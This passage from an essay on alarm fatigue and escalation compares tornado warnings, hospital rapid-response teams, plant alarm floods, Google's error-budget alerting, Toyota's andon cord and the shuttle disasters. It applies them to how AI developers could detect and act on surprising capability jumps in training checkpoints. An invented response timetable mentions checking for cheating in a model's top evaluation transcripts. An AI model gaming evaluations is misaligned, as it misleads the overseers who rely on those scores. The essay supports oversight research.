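Misses can damage trust too, because they give people a reason to doubt that no alarm means no danger. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and misses lowered trust in the US National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future tornado warnings. A developer that raises its alarm threshold to protect staff trust may therefore lose some of that trust through the extra misses. But the study asked about intentions, which may differ from what people do when a storm arrives.

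### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties across areas with different ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences, it finds that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

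This is the most worrying result in the weather research because it concerns actual deaths. But the economists didn't observe whether people took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also have more people in vulnerable homes, or storms that are harder to forecast, and a statistical model can't adjust perfectly for all such differences.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people in 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or a warning there and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

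How often people thought false alarms happened didn't predict what they did. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. It isn't clear how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could have made them complacent. The evidence is also weaker than the number of interviews, 804, might suggest, because the false-alarm ratio came from only 17 counties and only 11% of the households sampled took part.

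Lim and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. A county's official false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

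Lim's null result doesn't seem to be due to the study being too small. The published odds and p-values imply, at the 95% level, that a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio could cut the odds of acting by at most about 6% in Lim's data. The range in Trainor's data is roughly 7% to 28%, and it would be wider if the calculation allowed for the small number of counties. Both sets of data are therefore compatible with a small effect, but Lim's are evidence against a large one. However, Lim's respondents were recalling older events, which makes their answers less reliable.

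Other studies have equally mixed results. Lim and colleagues cite one in which lowering the false-alarm ratio for winter weather didn't significantly change how many people followed the warnings, and another in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. The evidence seems strong enough to reject the idea that a few false alarms will make everyone stop responding, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect, which could still lead to deaths when the warning is about a tornado.

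Even if the effect is real, raising the threshold for warnings may not save lives. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the harm from more false alarms was about equal to the harm from shorter notice, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other. Since 2012, US forecasters have moved towards fewer false alarms, and they now detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice.

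### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies included staff at an AI developer. Anthropic surveyed its staff about what its models could do, not about how staff had responded to earlier warnings. How well the hospital and weather results apply to AI developers is therefore a matter of judgement.

Major alarms seem unlikely to overload staff. The developer in the earlier example, with 40 checkpoints a year, would get between five and six alarms a year from its first test, and a San Francisco nurse could hear that many in half an hour. Overload becomes more likely if staff receive every unusual number. With 100 metrics per checkpoint and a 5% false alarm rate on each, they would get about five false flags per checkpoint, or 200 a year. They would probably stop reading them, so a developer should combine such signals before alerting anyone.

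Distrust is a more serious risk because alarms are so rare that each one strongly affects what managers think of the system. In the same example, 32% of alarms are real, so there is a 31% chance that a new manager's first three alarms will all be false. The manager may conclude that the system doesn't work, even though it is performing as designed. Telling managers in advance to expect about two false alarms for each real one should soften the disappointment.

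A false alarm is also more disruptive for a developer than for a household. People who shelter from a tornado that never comes lose a few minutes, and Lim's respondents said they felt relief and gratitude when a warning proved false. A manager who loses a week of training to a needless hold will probably feel less grateful, so the tornado studies may understate how quickly false alarms would reduce goodwill inside a company.

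Nurses and forecasters also find out quickly whether an alarm was right, because a nurse can usually tell at the bedside and a tornado warning soon expires. At an AI developer, finding out may take months, or the answer may remain in dispute, as with METR's view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed its threshold. Staff then have to rely on someone's judgment, and a manager can call an alarm false before anyone has shown that it was. A third label, "unresolved," would keep such cases from counting against the next alarm. In Trainor's survey, people who trusted their local weather provider more thought false alarms were less common, regardless of the official figures, so the reputation of whoever raises an alarm may matter as much as the alarm's record.

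Commercial pressure complicates the comparison further. A hospital gains nothing from a cardiac arrest, but a capability jump may give a developer its best product of the year. Managers may readily believe that the model is much better but doubt that it is dangerous enough to delay. This could look like alarm fatigue, but reducing the number of false alarms wouldn't fix it. One way to tell the two apart is to check which alarms staff neglect. Staff with alarm fatigue would be slow to respond to all alarms, including those that need only a retest, whereas commercial pressure would mainly delay responses to those that threaten a release date.

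The hospital and tornado studies are least useful for the problem of a rising baseline. Drew and colleagues write that hospital staff come to see constant noise as normal at work, but they didn't test whether this changes what staff consider dangerous. The problem could be worse at an AI developer, where the baseline rises with every model. At Anthropic, informal staff estimates of the speed-up from AI tripled between spring and October 2026, and someone who joined in October might consider the higher figure normal. Staff could guard against this by listing the tasks they expect AI to remain unable to do for a year, then comparing each new model with that list as well as with its predecessor.

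A developer could also measure fatigue directly by logging when each alarm went off, when someone first looked into it and what they found, then checking whether responses slow down after a run of false alarms. Six major alarms a year are too few for this, so the log should include minor ones that led only to a retest. It should also record how busy staff were, because a heavy workload could also slow responses, an explanation the early nurse studies couldn't rule out.

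## Which escalation rules have worked in hospitals and engineering?

Logging response times can show that staff are slow to act on alarms, but staff also need to know who should act and by when. Hospitals, process plants, software companies and Toyota's car factories have rules for this, and those rules cover the first few minutes and hours in much more detail than AI developers' published safety policies do.

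### Hospital rapid response

Hospital patients often show measurable warning signs before they become critically ill. In the usual chain of command, a worried nurse calls a junior doctor, who may call a more senior one, while the patient gets worse. A *rapid response system* lets any nurse directly call a team with intensive care skills as soon as the patient meets criteria the hospital set in advance.

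Many British hospitals take those criteria from NEWS2, an early warning score published by the Royal College of Physicians (2017). A nurse scores six measurements from 0 to 3, depending on how far each is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. This table shows the scores for an invented patient with an infection at three times in one night.

| | 10 p.m. | Points | 2 a.m. | Points | 3 a.m. | Points |
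|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 19 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 | 92% | 2 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 112 | 0 | 104 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Pulse | 94 | 1 | 104 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 1 | 38.5 °C | 1 | 38.6 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** | | **6** | | **9** |

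The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out the response to each total score. At 3, a registered nurse assesses the patient, decides whether to escalate, and has the measurements repeated within six hours. At 5 or more, the nurse immediately tells the medical team and asks for an urgent assessment, and staff repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills carries out an emergency assessment, and monitoring becomes continuous.

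None of this patient's readings scores 3, so a rule that looked only for one extreme value would not have raised an alarm at any point that night. The first version of the score treated a single 3 as equal to a total of 5. The college dropped that rule because it added 40% to the workload and found only 3% more bad outcomes. A ward doctor still responds to a single 3, but less urgently. The running total for checkpoints follows similar logic, since several modest surprises can matter more than one large one.

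The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) predicts deterioration fairly well. In a study of 35,585 admissions to a British hospital, it beat 33 other scores at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or need intensive care within 24 hours. But members of the group that designed NEWS ran the study, and good prediction doesn't show that calling a team to high-scoring patients saves lives.

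The first randomised trial of emergency teams predates NEWS and had a disappointing result. The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before, then compared them over six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | No team | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
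| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned moves to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Any of these three outcomes | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls almost tripled, but none of the differences in outcome was close to statistical significance. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams proves more difficult than anticipated*, think the most likely reason is that the trial was too small. The investigators had planned to detect a 30% reduction with 18 hospitals, but bad outcomes were rarer and hospitals varied more than expected. They later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

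Staff also called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If a team prevented 30% of bad outcomes among the patients it reached, but reached only 30% of those at risk, it would reduce bad outcomes by 9% overall, which is about the difference seen in the trial. Under-use could therefore hide a useful team's effect, although this calculation doesn't prove that the teams worked.

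Before-and-after studies report much better results. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* cites one in which unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions after a hospital introduced a team. But in MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from baseline across the two groups combined, and a study with no control group could easily have attributed that improvement to a new team. A Cochrane review (a systematic review of the medical evidence) found only two randomised trials, MERIT and one that reported fewer deaths. It called the evidence inconclusive, according to *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*.

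The number of calls may matter too. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower mortality at a hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff, whereas MERIT hospitals spent four. Staff there made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate. The study covered one hospital and had no random assignment, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer that announces an alarm procedure and trains people once shouldn't expect them to use it much.

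### Why staff don't call

Hospital researchers use the term *afferent limb failure* when a patient meets the criteria for calling a rapid response team and staff call late or not at all. Staff may fail to notice the problem, record it or act on it. In an Australian study summarised in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, the main difficulty was getting staff to act. Of 23 unstable patients, 42% did not get an appropriate response, though most of the staff involved had recognised the criteria and were worried. The most common reason they gave was that they thought the ward had the situation under control.

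The same review describes a Brazilian hospital where calls came between half an hour and a day late for 246 of 1,148 patients. Doctors were late in 29% of cases and nurses in 18%. Patients whose teams came late were more likely to die, though they may also have been harder to diagnose. Perhaps people who are confident they can handle a problem themselves wait longer to ask for help. If so, senior researchers at an AI developer may need the rule more than new staff.

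*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 interview and observation studies with 599 participants in seven countries. Staff feared looking stupid or being reprimanded. Some members of the teams they called complained on arrival that the call had been unnecessary, and some ward doctors felt that a nurse who called had bypassed them. Junior staff described warning a senior colleague who did nothing, then being blamed when the patient collapsed.

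A clear protocol helped because it gave staff permission to go around the hierarchy. One person told the researchers that "once you call you're protected." But some doctors complained that nurses treated the call as the end of their responsibility. An engineer who reports a strange checkpoint should stay involved after reporting it, because that engineer knows best what looked strange.

People may hesitate to call a response team even when it is polite. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at an Ontario hospital, who mostly liked the response team. They still hesitated when they thought the team was busy, and some found it intimidating that a call went out over the hospital's loudspeakers. One nurse found the next call easier after the team said that calling had been fine. Fitzgerald works on the team, and three of the six nurses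 knew this, so they may have described it more kindly than they would have to a stranger.

### Alarms in control rooms

At a nuclear or chemical plant, alarms usually reach the right person, but too many go off at once. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but operators thought it meant the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost coolant equal to more than a third of its cooling system's capacity. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

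Industry eventually wrote standards to prevent this. The two main ones, EEMUA 191 (a guide from an association of equipment users) and ISA-18.2 (from the International Society of Automation), count something as an alarm only if it signals a problem that an operator must act on. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. Information that requires no response can go on a screen or in a log.

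The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) turns the two standards into targets. An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because it takes roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see whether the correction worked. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an *alarm flood*, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high; if half are high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or its alarms are badly prioritised.

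The evidence for these rules comes mostly from accidents. At Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The accident is strong evidence that alarm floods are dangerous, but it doesn't show that ten is the right limit or how many accidents the standards have prevented.

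A company can also know the limit on alarms and still exceed it for hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated a fire on 20 September 2022 at a BP-run refinery near Toledo, Ohio. BP's own guidance defined more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. Control room staff received 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours, an average of 52 every ten minutes. At 6:10 p.m. a high-priority alarm warned that a drum meant for fuel gas was filling with liquid. Over the next few minutes 55 alarms came in, and an operator didn't radio the workers outside until 6:17. They quickly drained the drum onto the ground, and at 6:46 the vapour caught fire and killed two of them.

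The Board thinks shutting the unit down earlier would probably have let staff catch up with the alarms and find the source of the liquid. It lists as one of the causes the failure to shut down, whether through the workers' authority to stop unsafe work or by other means. BP had a threshold for identifying an alarm flood, but reaching it didn't lead to a shutdown. A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance to put the model on hold if alarms arrive faster than staff can triage them.

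A plant could also meet a monthly target of one alarm every ten minutes on average and still have a disastrous flood of alarms one afternoon. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for each flood's length, total alarms and peak rate. By May 2025 the society had agreed to do so, according to the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The refinery, now under another owner, tracks its floods every day.

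The hourly limits hardly matter for an AI developer with about six major alarms a year. A flood of alarms is most likely on the day a much stronger checkpoint arrives and pushes dozens of dashboards past their thresholds at once. Staff will need those alarms grouped under the checkpoint that caused them, with the most serious result at the top.

### Software operations

Companies that run large online services have failures every week, so they get more practice at escalation than nuclear plants do. They usually grade each incident by how badly it affects users, and this *severity level* determines who has to respond, how fast, and who else must be told. At any given time, an engineer is *on call* and can typically undo a recent change or take a feature offline without asking a manager. Afterwards, many companies hold a *blameless review*, in which they assume that people acted sensibly on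 what they knew and look for what made the mistake easy to make. The hospital interviews suggest a good reason to avoid blame, since fear of it was one reason nurses didn't call.

The most precise part of the system is the rule for when to wake somebody. Suppose a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is its *error budget*, the number of failures it can have and still keep the promise. The *burn rate* is how fast it uses the budget, with a rate of 1 using exactly all of it in 30 days. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends waking the on-call engineer at a burn rate of 14.4 over one hour. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so that hour uses

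14.4 × 1/720 = 0.02, or 2% of the budget

At that rate the whole budget would be gone in 50 hours. Slower losses get slower responses.

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Wake the on-call engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Wake the on-call engineer |
| 3 | 1 day | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for the next working day |
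| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

An alert goes off only if the burn rate is too high over both windows. The long window filters out problems too small to matter, since five minutes at a rate of 14.4 would use less than 0.2% of the budget. The short window checks that the problem is still happening. If 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the hourly average stays above the limit for most of the next hour, so an alert based on it alone would keep sounding after the fault was fixed. With the short window added, the alert stops within about five minutes of the fix.

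Google warns against the simpler method of alerting only after the error rate has stayed high continuously for some time. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and the alert requires ten unbroken minutes of high errors. The alert never goes off, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly budget. A developer would make the same mistake by requiring three checkpoints in a row to beat their forecasts, since one ordinary score would restart the count.

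The safety buffer below a capability threshold can also be treated as a budget. Suppose a model has 5 points of buffer left and its developer needs two months to build safeguards. At the normal pace of 14 points a year, the buffer will last more than four months, so the developer can respond during working hours. If the model has just gained 3 points in a month, the buffer will last less than two months at that pace, so somebody should look at it that night.

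A gain of 3 points could easily be noise when each score has a typical error of 1.5. Google has the same problem with services that few people use. At ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and wakes an engineer, often unnecessarily. Google recommends combining small services that tend to fail together, or generating artificial requests to provide more data. An AI developer can similarly pool several tests or test checkpoints more often. Google says its method has worked well, but its evidence is its own experience with services that produce far more data than 40 checkpoints a year.

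### Toyota's cord

Each worker on a Toyota assembly line has a rope or, now often, a button within reach. Using it lights a lamp on a board called an *andon* and summons a team leader. The line keeps moving to a fixed position at the end of the current work cycle, and Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that this gives the team leader time to solve the problem. If the line does stop, every workstation stops at the same point in its job, which makes restarting much easier.

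The delay is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog (2026), which cites a handbook on Toyota's methods. If the leader and the worker fix the problem in that time, as usually happens, a second pull of the cord cancels the stop. If nobody comes, or nobody can fix it, the line stops without anyone having to decide to stop it.

After someone pulls the cord on a Toyota line, the line stops if nobody does anything more, so a distracted leader or a hesitant worker can't accidentally let a known problem through. This default may be the most useful idea in any of the four systems. By contrast, in the Australian hospital study, a patient whose nurse thought the ward was coping went without the team, and at Toledo, the unit kept running because nobody shut it down.

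Workers are supposed to pull the andon cord even if they only suspect a problem, and Lean Blog (2014) describes team leaders who arrive within seconds and help instead of shouting. According to a 2007 BBC report cited in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012), workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at one Toyota plant and about twice a week at Ford. The comparison shows that installing a cord doesn't make people use it, but nobody seems to have tested how much the pulls improved the cars separately from everything else Toyota does differently.

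The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* predicts that a Toyota worker who moved to another company and got yelled at for pulling the cord to stop the line might never pull it there again. It also describes a "futility factor," in which people feel safe to speak up but stop bothering because nothing changes. An AI developer could thank everyone who raises an alarm and still get few alarms if the reporters never hear what happened next.

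### The rules they share

Hospitals, plants and software teams write down in advance which readings require a response, so a nurse or an engineer doesn't have to argue that a case is serious enough. But people should also be able to raise an alarm when the written criteria aren't met. The Ontario nurses could call because they were worried, even if no reading was abnormal, and at Toyota a suspicion is enough. The Royal College of Physicians tells staff to assume a patient's confusion is new when they can't tell whether it is.

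A specific person must be assigned to respond to alarms and have time to do it. Nurses hesitate to call a response team they think is busy, and an engineer will probably hesitate to interrupt a colleague who is two days from a release. The on-call evaluator at a developer should therefore have no deadlines during their on-call week, and shouldn't report to the manager of the training run.

Each step also needs a time limit and a default, but Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for triage. Toyota can give its leader seconds to respond because a loose bolt is easy to see. Confirming a capability jump may take weeks, so a deadline for confirming it makes little sense, but the developer can set deadlines for acknowledging the alarm, checking for common faults and making an interim decision.

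Finally, nobody should suffer for a call that turns out to be false. The evidence for this rule is mostly interviews, which show the reasons people give but not how many more calls a kinder response would produce. Still, the rule has little downside, because a company can count false alarms by test without counting them by person.

### An illustration: the first three days

This timetable is invented, and no developer is known to use it. A checkpoint scores 6 points above its forecast on a general index. Forecasts are typically off by 1.5 points, and the company has set its limit at three times that, or 4.5 points. The training run saves a checkpoint every six hours.

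| Hour | What staff and software do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software limits the checkpoint to a small testing group and pages the on-call evaluator | The page goes to a deputy after 15 minutes and to the head of evaluations after 30 |
| 1 | The evaluator looks for changes to the scoring script, extra attempts and cheating in the top transcripts | The limits on access stay |
| 3 | The evaluator repeats the test, and another team starts a second test with different tasks | The head of evaluations assigns someone else |
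| 6 | The run reaches its next save, and the evaluator and a colleague can cancel the pause if they have found the fault | Training pauses |
| 12 | The evaluator sends the safety executive a probability, a range and the results so far | The executive gets the raw results |
| 24 | The executive extends the pause, eases it or lifts it, and writes down why | The pause continues, and the CEO takes over the decision |
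| 72 | The executive reviews the decision with someone from outside the project and tells the person who raised the alarm | The pause continues, and the board hears about it |

The pause at hour 6 works like Toyota's fixed position. In the earlier example, 32% of the first test's alarms were real, which is above the trigger for a full hold whether a miss is 50 times or only 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The run therefore pauses by default unless staff find a good reason to cancel within the six hours. Because it stops at a save, it loses time but no work. With access already limited, six more hours of training probably add little risk. A developer that thinks the model might do harm during training should pause at once.

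To cancel the pause, the two people have to name a specific fault and show that the corrected score is within the limit. A reassuring second test doesn't settle whether to continue the pause, because a chance of nearly 5% remains, and whether that justifies a hold depends on how bad a miss would be. The company should make that judgment long before the alarm, because at hour 12 everyone will know which answer keeps the project on schedule.

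False alarms would stop training for only a small part of the year. The example developer's first test produces 3.8 false alarms a year. If staff trace half of them to a fault within six hours, the other 1.9 lead to a pause. If the executive lifts each pause at hour 24, training stops for about 34 hours a year, or 0.4% of the time. Pauses that last weeks would quickly raise that figure, so the written decision at hour 24 matters for the budget as well as for safety.

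The same clock should start when an employee raises a concern but no test has triggered an alarm. The evaluator should first try to see what the employee saw, within the hour if possible. Since such concerns may be much more common than surprising scores, the company might make the pause automatic only after the evaluator has reproduced the result.

A procedure that staff use six times a year will deteriorate between uses. One remedy, based on Google's artificial requests, is to plant a false high score every couple of months, without warning the evaluator, and time each step of the response. Only the head of evaluations and one colleague would need to know, so that they can end the drill before it pauses a real run. The first drill will probably reveal a mundane fault, such as a page that goes to a former employee.

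## What happens when staff raise a concern and managers disagree?

A good escalation rule gets an alarm to someone with the authority to act on it, but that person may still decide to carry on after seeing the evidence. NASA lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven, after managers disagreed with engineers who were worried about the problem that caused the accident. Investigators later reconstructed both disputes in detail, so these cases are unusually good evidence of how a correct warning can fail.

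### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that it would be about 26 °F (−3 °C) at the launch site the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster, and cold made them stiff and slow to seal. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C). After that flight, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had seen jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

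According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol's head of engineering, Bob Lund, advised NASA by telephone that evening not to launch below 53 °F. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 °F. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

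Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw they weren't getting through. A senior manager told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

Contractors normally had to show NASA that they were ready to fly. Thiokol manager Robert Lund testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and that he didn't notice the reversal until days later. Another Thiokol manager, Allan McDonald, told the Rogers Commission that the company recommended launching because it found the temperature evidence inconclusive. Under the normal rule, inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to wait.

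The engineers could not have supplied proof. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held on the day of the launch, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. Under the formula for setting a trigger, requiring 95% certainty of disaster before delaying a launch makes sense only if a needless delay is 19 times as bad as losing the shuttle. Nobody at NASA believed that, but the people on the call were arguing about rubber and temperature and never discussed the change in the standard of proof.

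An AI developer could easily make the same switch. A manager who asks staff to show that a checkpoint is dangerous, instead of asking them to show that it isn't, sets a very different threshold for action, and an early alarm will rarely meet it.

### A warning that stopped too low

The warning about Challenger also did not reach the people who decided on the launch. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, with contractors at Level IV and the final decision at Level I. After the first call, Judson Lovingood, a deputy project manager, thought the Level II manager should hear about the problem. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to report it to a higher level.

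The senior managers didn't know that Thiokol had advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. They also didn't know that damaged O-rings had led to a formal restriction on launches, in force since July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. He testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-rings, but the commission found no mention of them in several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

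Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the best-known explanation of how NASA got into this position, which comes from a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She argued that for years, engineers had found damage that the design didn't allow for, analysed it and concluded that there was enough margin to fly again. Each safe flight made the damage seem more normal, a process she called the *normalization of deviance*. In her view, the managers weren't knowingly gambling with lives. By January 1986, anyone who said that a leaking joint was a reason to stop was contradicting years of official analysis, some of it their own. Boisjoly's main chart that night included the reasons for continuing to fly in ordinary conditions.

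When managers break good rules, a company can enforce the rules. Vaughan's account is more troubling because people can follow every procedure and still gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a series of models that each beat their forecast, passed a review and did no visible harm, until nobody thought beating a forecast was worth reporting. A log of waived or downgraded alarms would help, provided that someone senior has to read the whole list each time an entry is added, because six waivers in a row look much worse together than they do one at a time.

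### Columbia and the missing photographs

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found seven foam losses from the same part of the tank, including this one, in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. Three months before the accident, NASA's safety office had estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off there on the next flight. It reached that figure partly by including the right-hand side of the tank, where nobody had ever seen a loss, and by leaving out three earlier losses on the left.

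Managers at the same review heard that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights. But only three of those flights were relevant, because only three were known to have lost foam from that spot. Three safe returns are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of serious damage as high as 63% each time foam is lost there. The review classed foam loss as an "accepted risk." NASA had asked for an analysis of the cause, but it let two more shuttles fly, the second of them Columbia, before the analysis was due.

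While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted images of its wing to check for damage. According to NASA (2013), Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, about getting pictures from classified military equipment, and Hale pursued the request. Spaceflight Now reports that the investigation board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one, and dropped the requests. The engineers assessing the damage had asked through their own department, outside the official route. They also could not get pictures without first showing that the damage was serious, which they needed the pictures to do.

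Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February. Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from a government mapping agency. Gehman said it was unknown whether the images would have changed the outcome.

The Challenger engineers asked for an expensive delay, while the Columbia engineers asked only for a photograph. In the earlier ladder of responses, the probability threshold is 1% or less for a retest and 4% to 20% for a full hold. A company that demands the same evidence for both will refuse checks that take very little effort. An engineer who wants to re-run a test on a surprising checkpoint shouldn't have to justify it to anyone outside the evaluation team.

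A separate safety office doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that NASA's shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

These cases can't show how often overruled engineers are right. Investigators examined both closely because the shuttles were lost, and nobody held an inquiry into the flights that returned safely after a manager overruled an engineer's objection.

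### Why people stay silent

About ten engineers took part in Thiokol's private discussion, and only two kept arguing against the launch. By Boisjoly's account, none of the others spoke in favour of it, but the managers could still take their silence for consent. If Lund had asked each engineer for a yes or no, he would probably have found it much harder to change his mind.

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School has studied what makes people speak up at work. She uses the term *psychological safety* for a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without being punished or humiliated. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, she expected the better-run units to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses there being more willing to report their errors. The study covered only eight units, so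 the result is only suggestive. A 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that people on psychologically safe teams were more likely to ask for help and discuss mistakes, but it couldn't show which caused which.

A developer should be careful about treating a low number of internal alarms as good news. If the number doubles after a new head of research arrives, the cause may be more surprising models or staff who are less afraid of their boss. Asking staff privately whether they held anything back would help the developer tell which.

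Psychological safety is not enough on its own. Boisjoly wasn't afraid to speak, and he said he had done all he could. But he lacked a rule requiring someone to answer him, or a way to take his concern past the four managers.

### The letter that OpenAI's board may not have received

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days. Reuters then reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter but had not seen the letter. It linked the warning to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Another person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the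 dismissal.

The public record doesn't show which account is right. The board's statement said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and didn't mention a discovery. Someone may have written a letter that reached only some directors, or none. An alarm system should at least make it possible to find out. A numbered receipt showing the date each director opened the message would have settled the question quickly.

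The researchers who raised the alarm may have been right that a capability had jumped. Reuters later reported that Q* had become the project code-named Strawberry, which led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If so, they noticed the start of one of the best-documented speed-ups in AI about ten months before the public saw the result, when pretraining loss did not show it. That would not settle whether a model that could do school mathematics justified the language about humanity. A person can be right that a capability has jumped and wrong about how dangerous it is, so a board should ask about the two separately.

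### Leaving, and being free to talk about it

Employees who lose the argument inside a company can resign and speak publicly, but until 2024 doing so at OpenAI could cost them their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

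In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns," and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism of risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who go public after other ways of raising concerns have failed.

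A company can fairly object to that last request, because someone who publishes details of an unreleased model may help competitors or attackers, and may be mistaken. But if staff can never go public, a company can ignore their warnings without consequence. The letter therefore made public disclosure a last resort and let companies protect genuine trade secrets.

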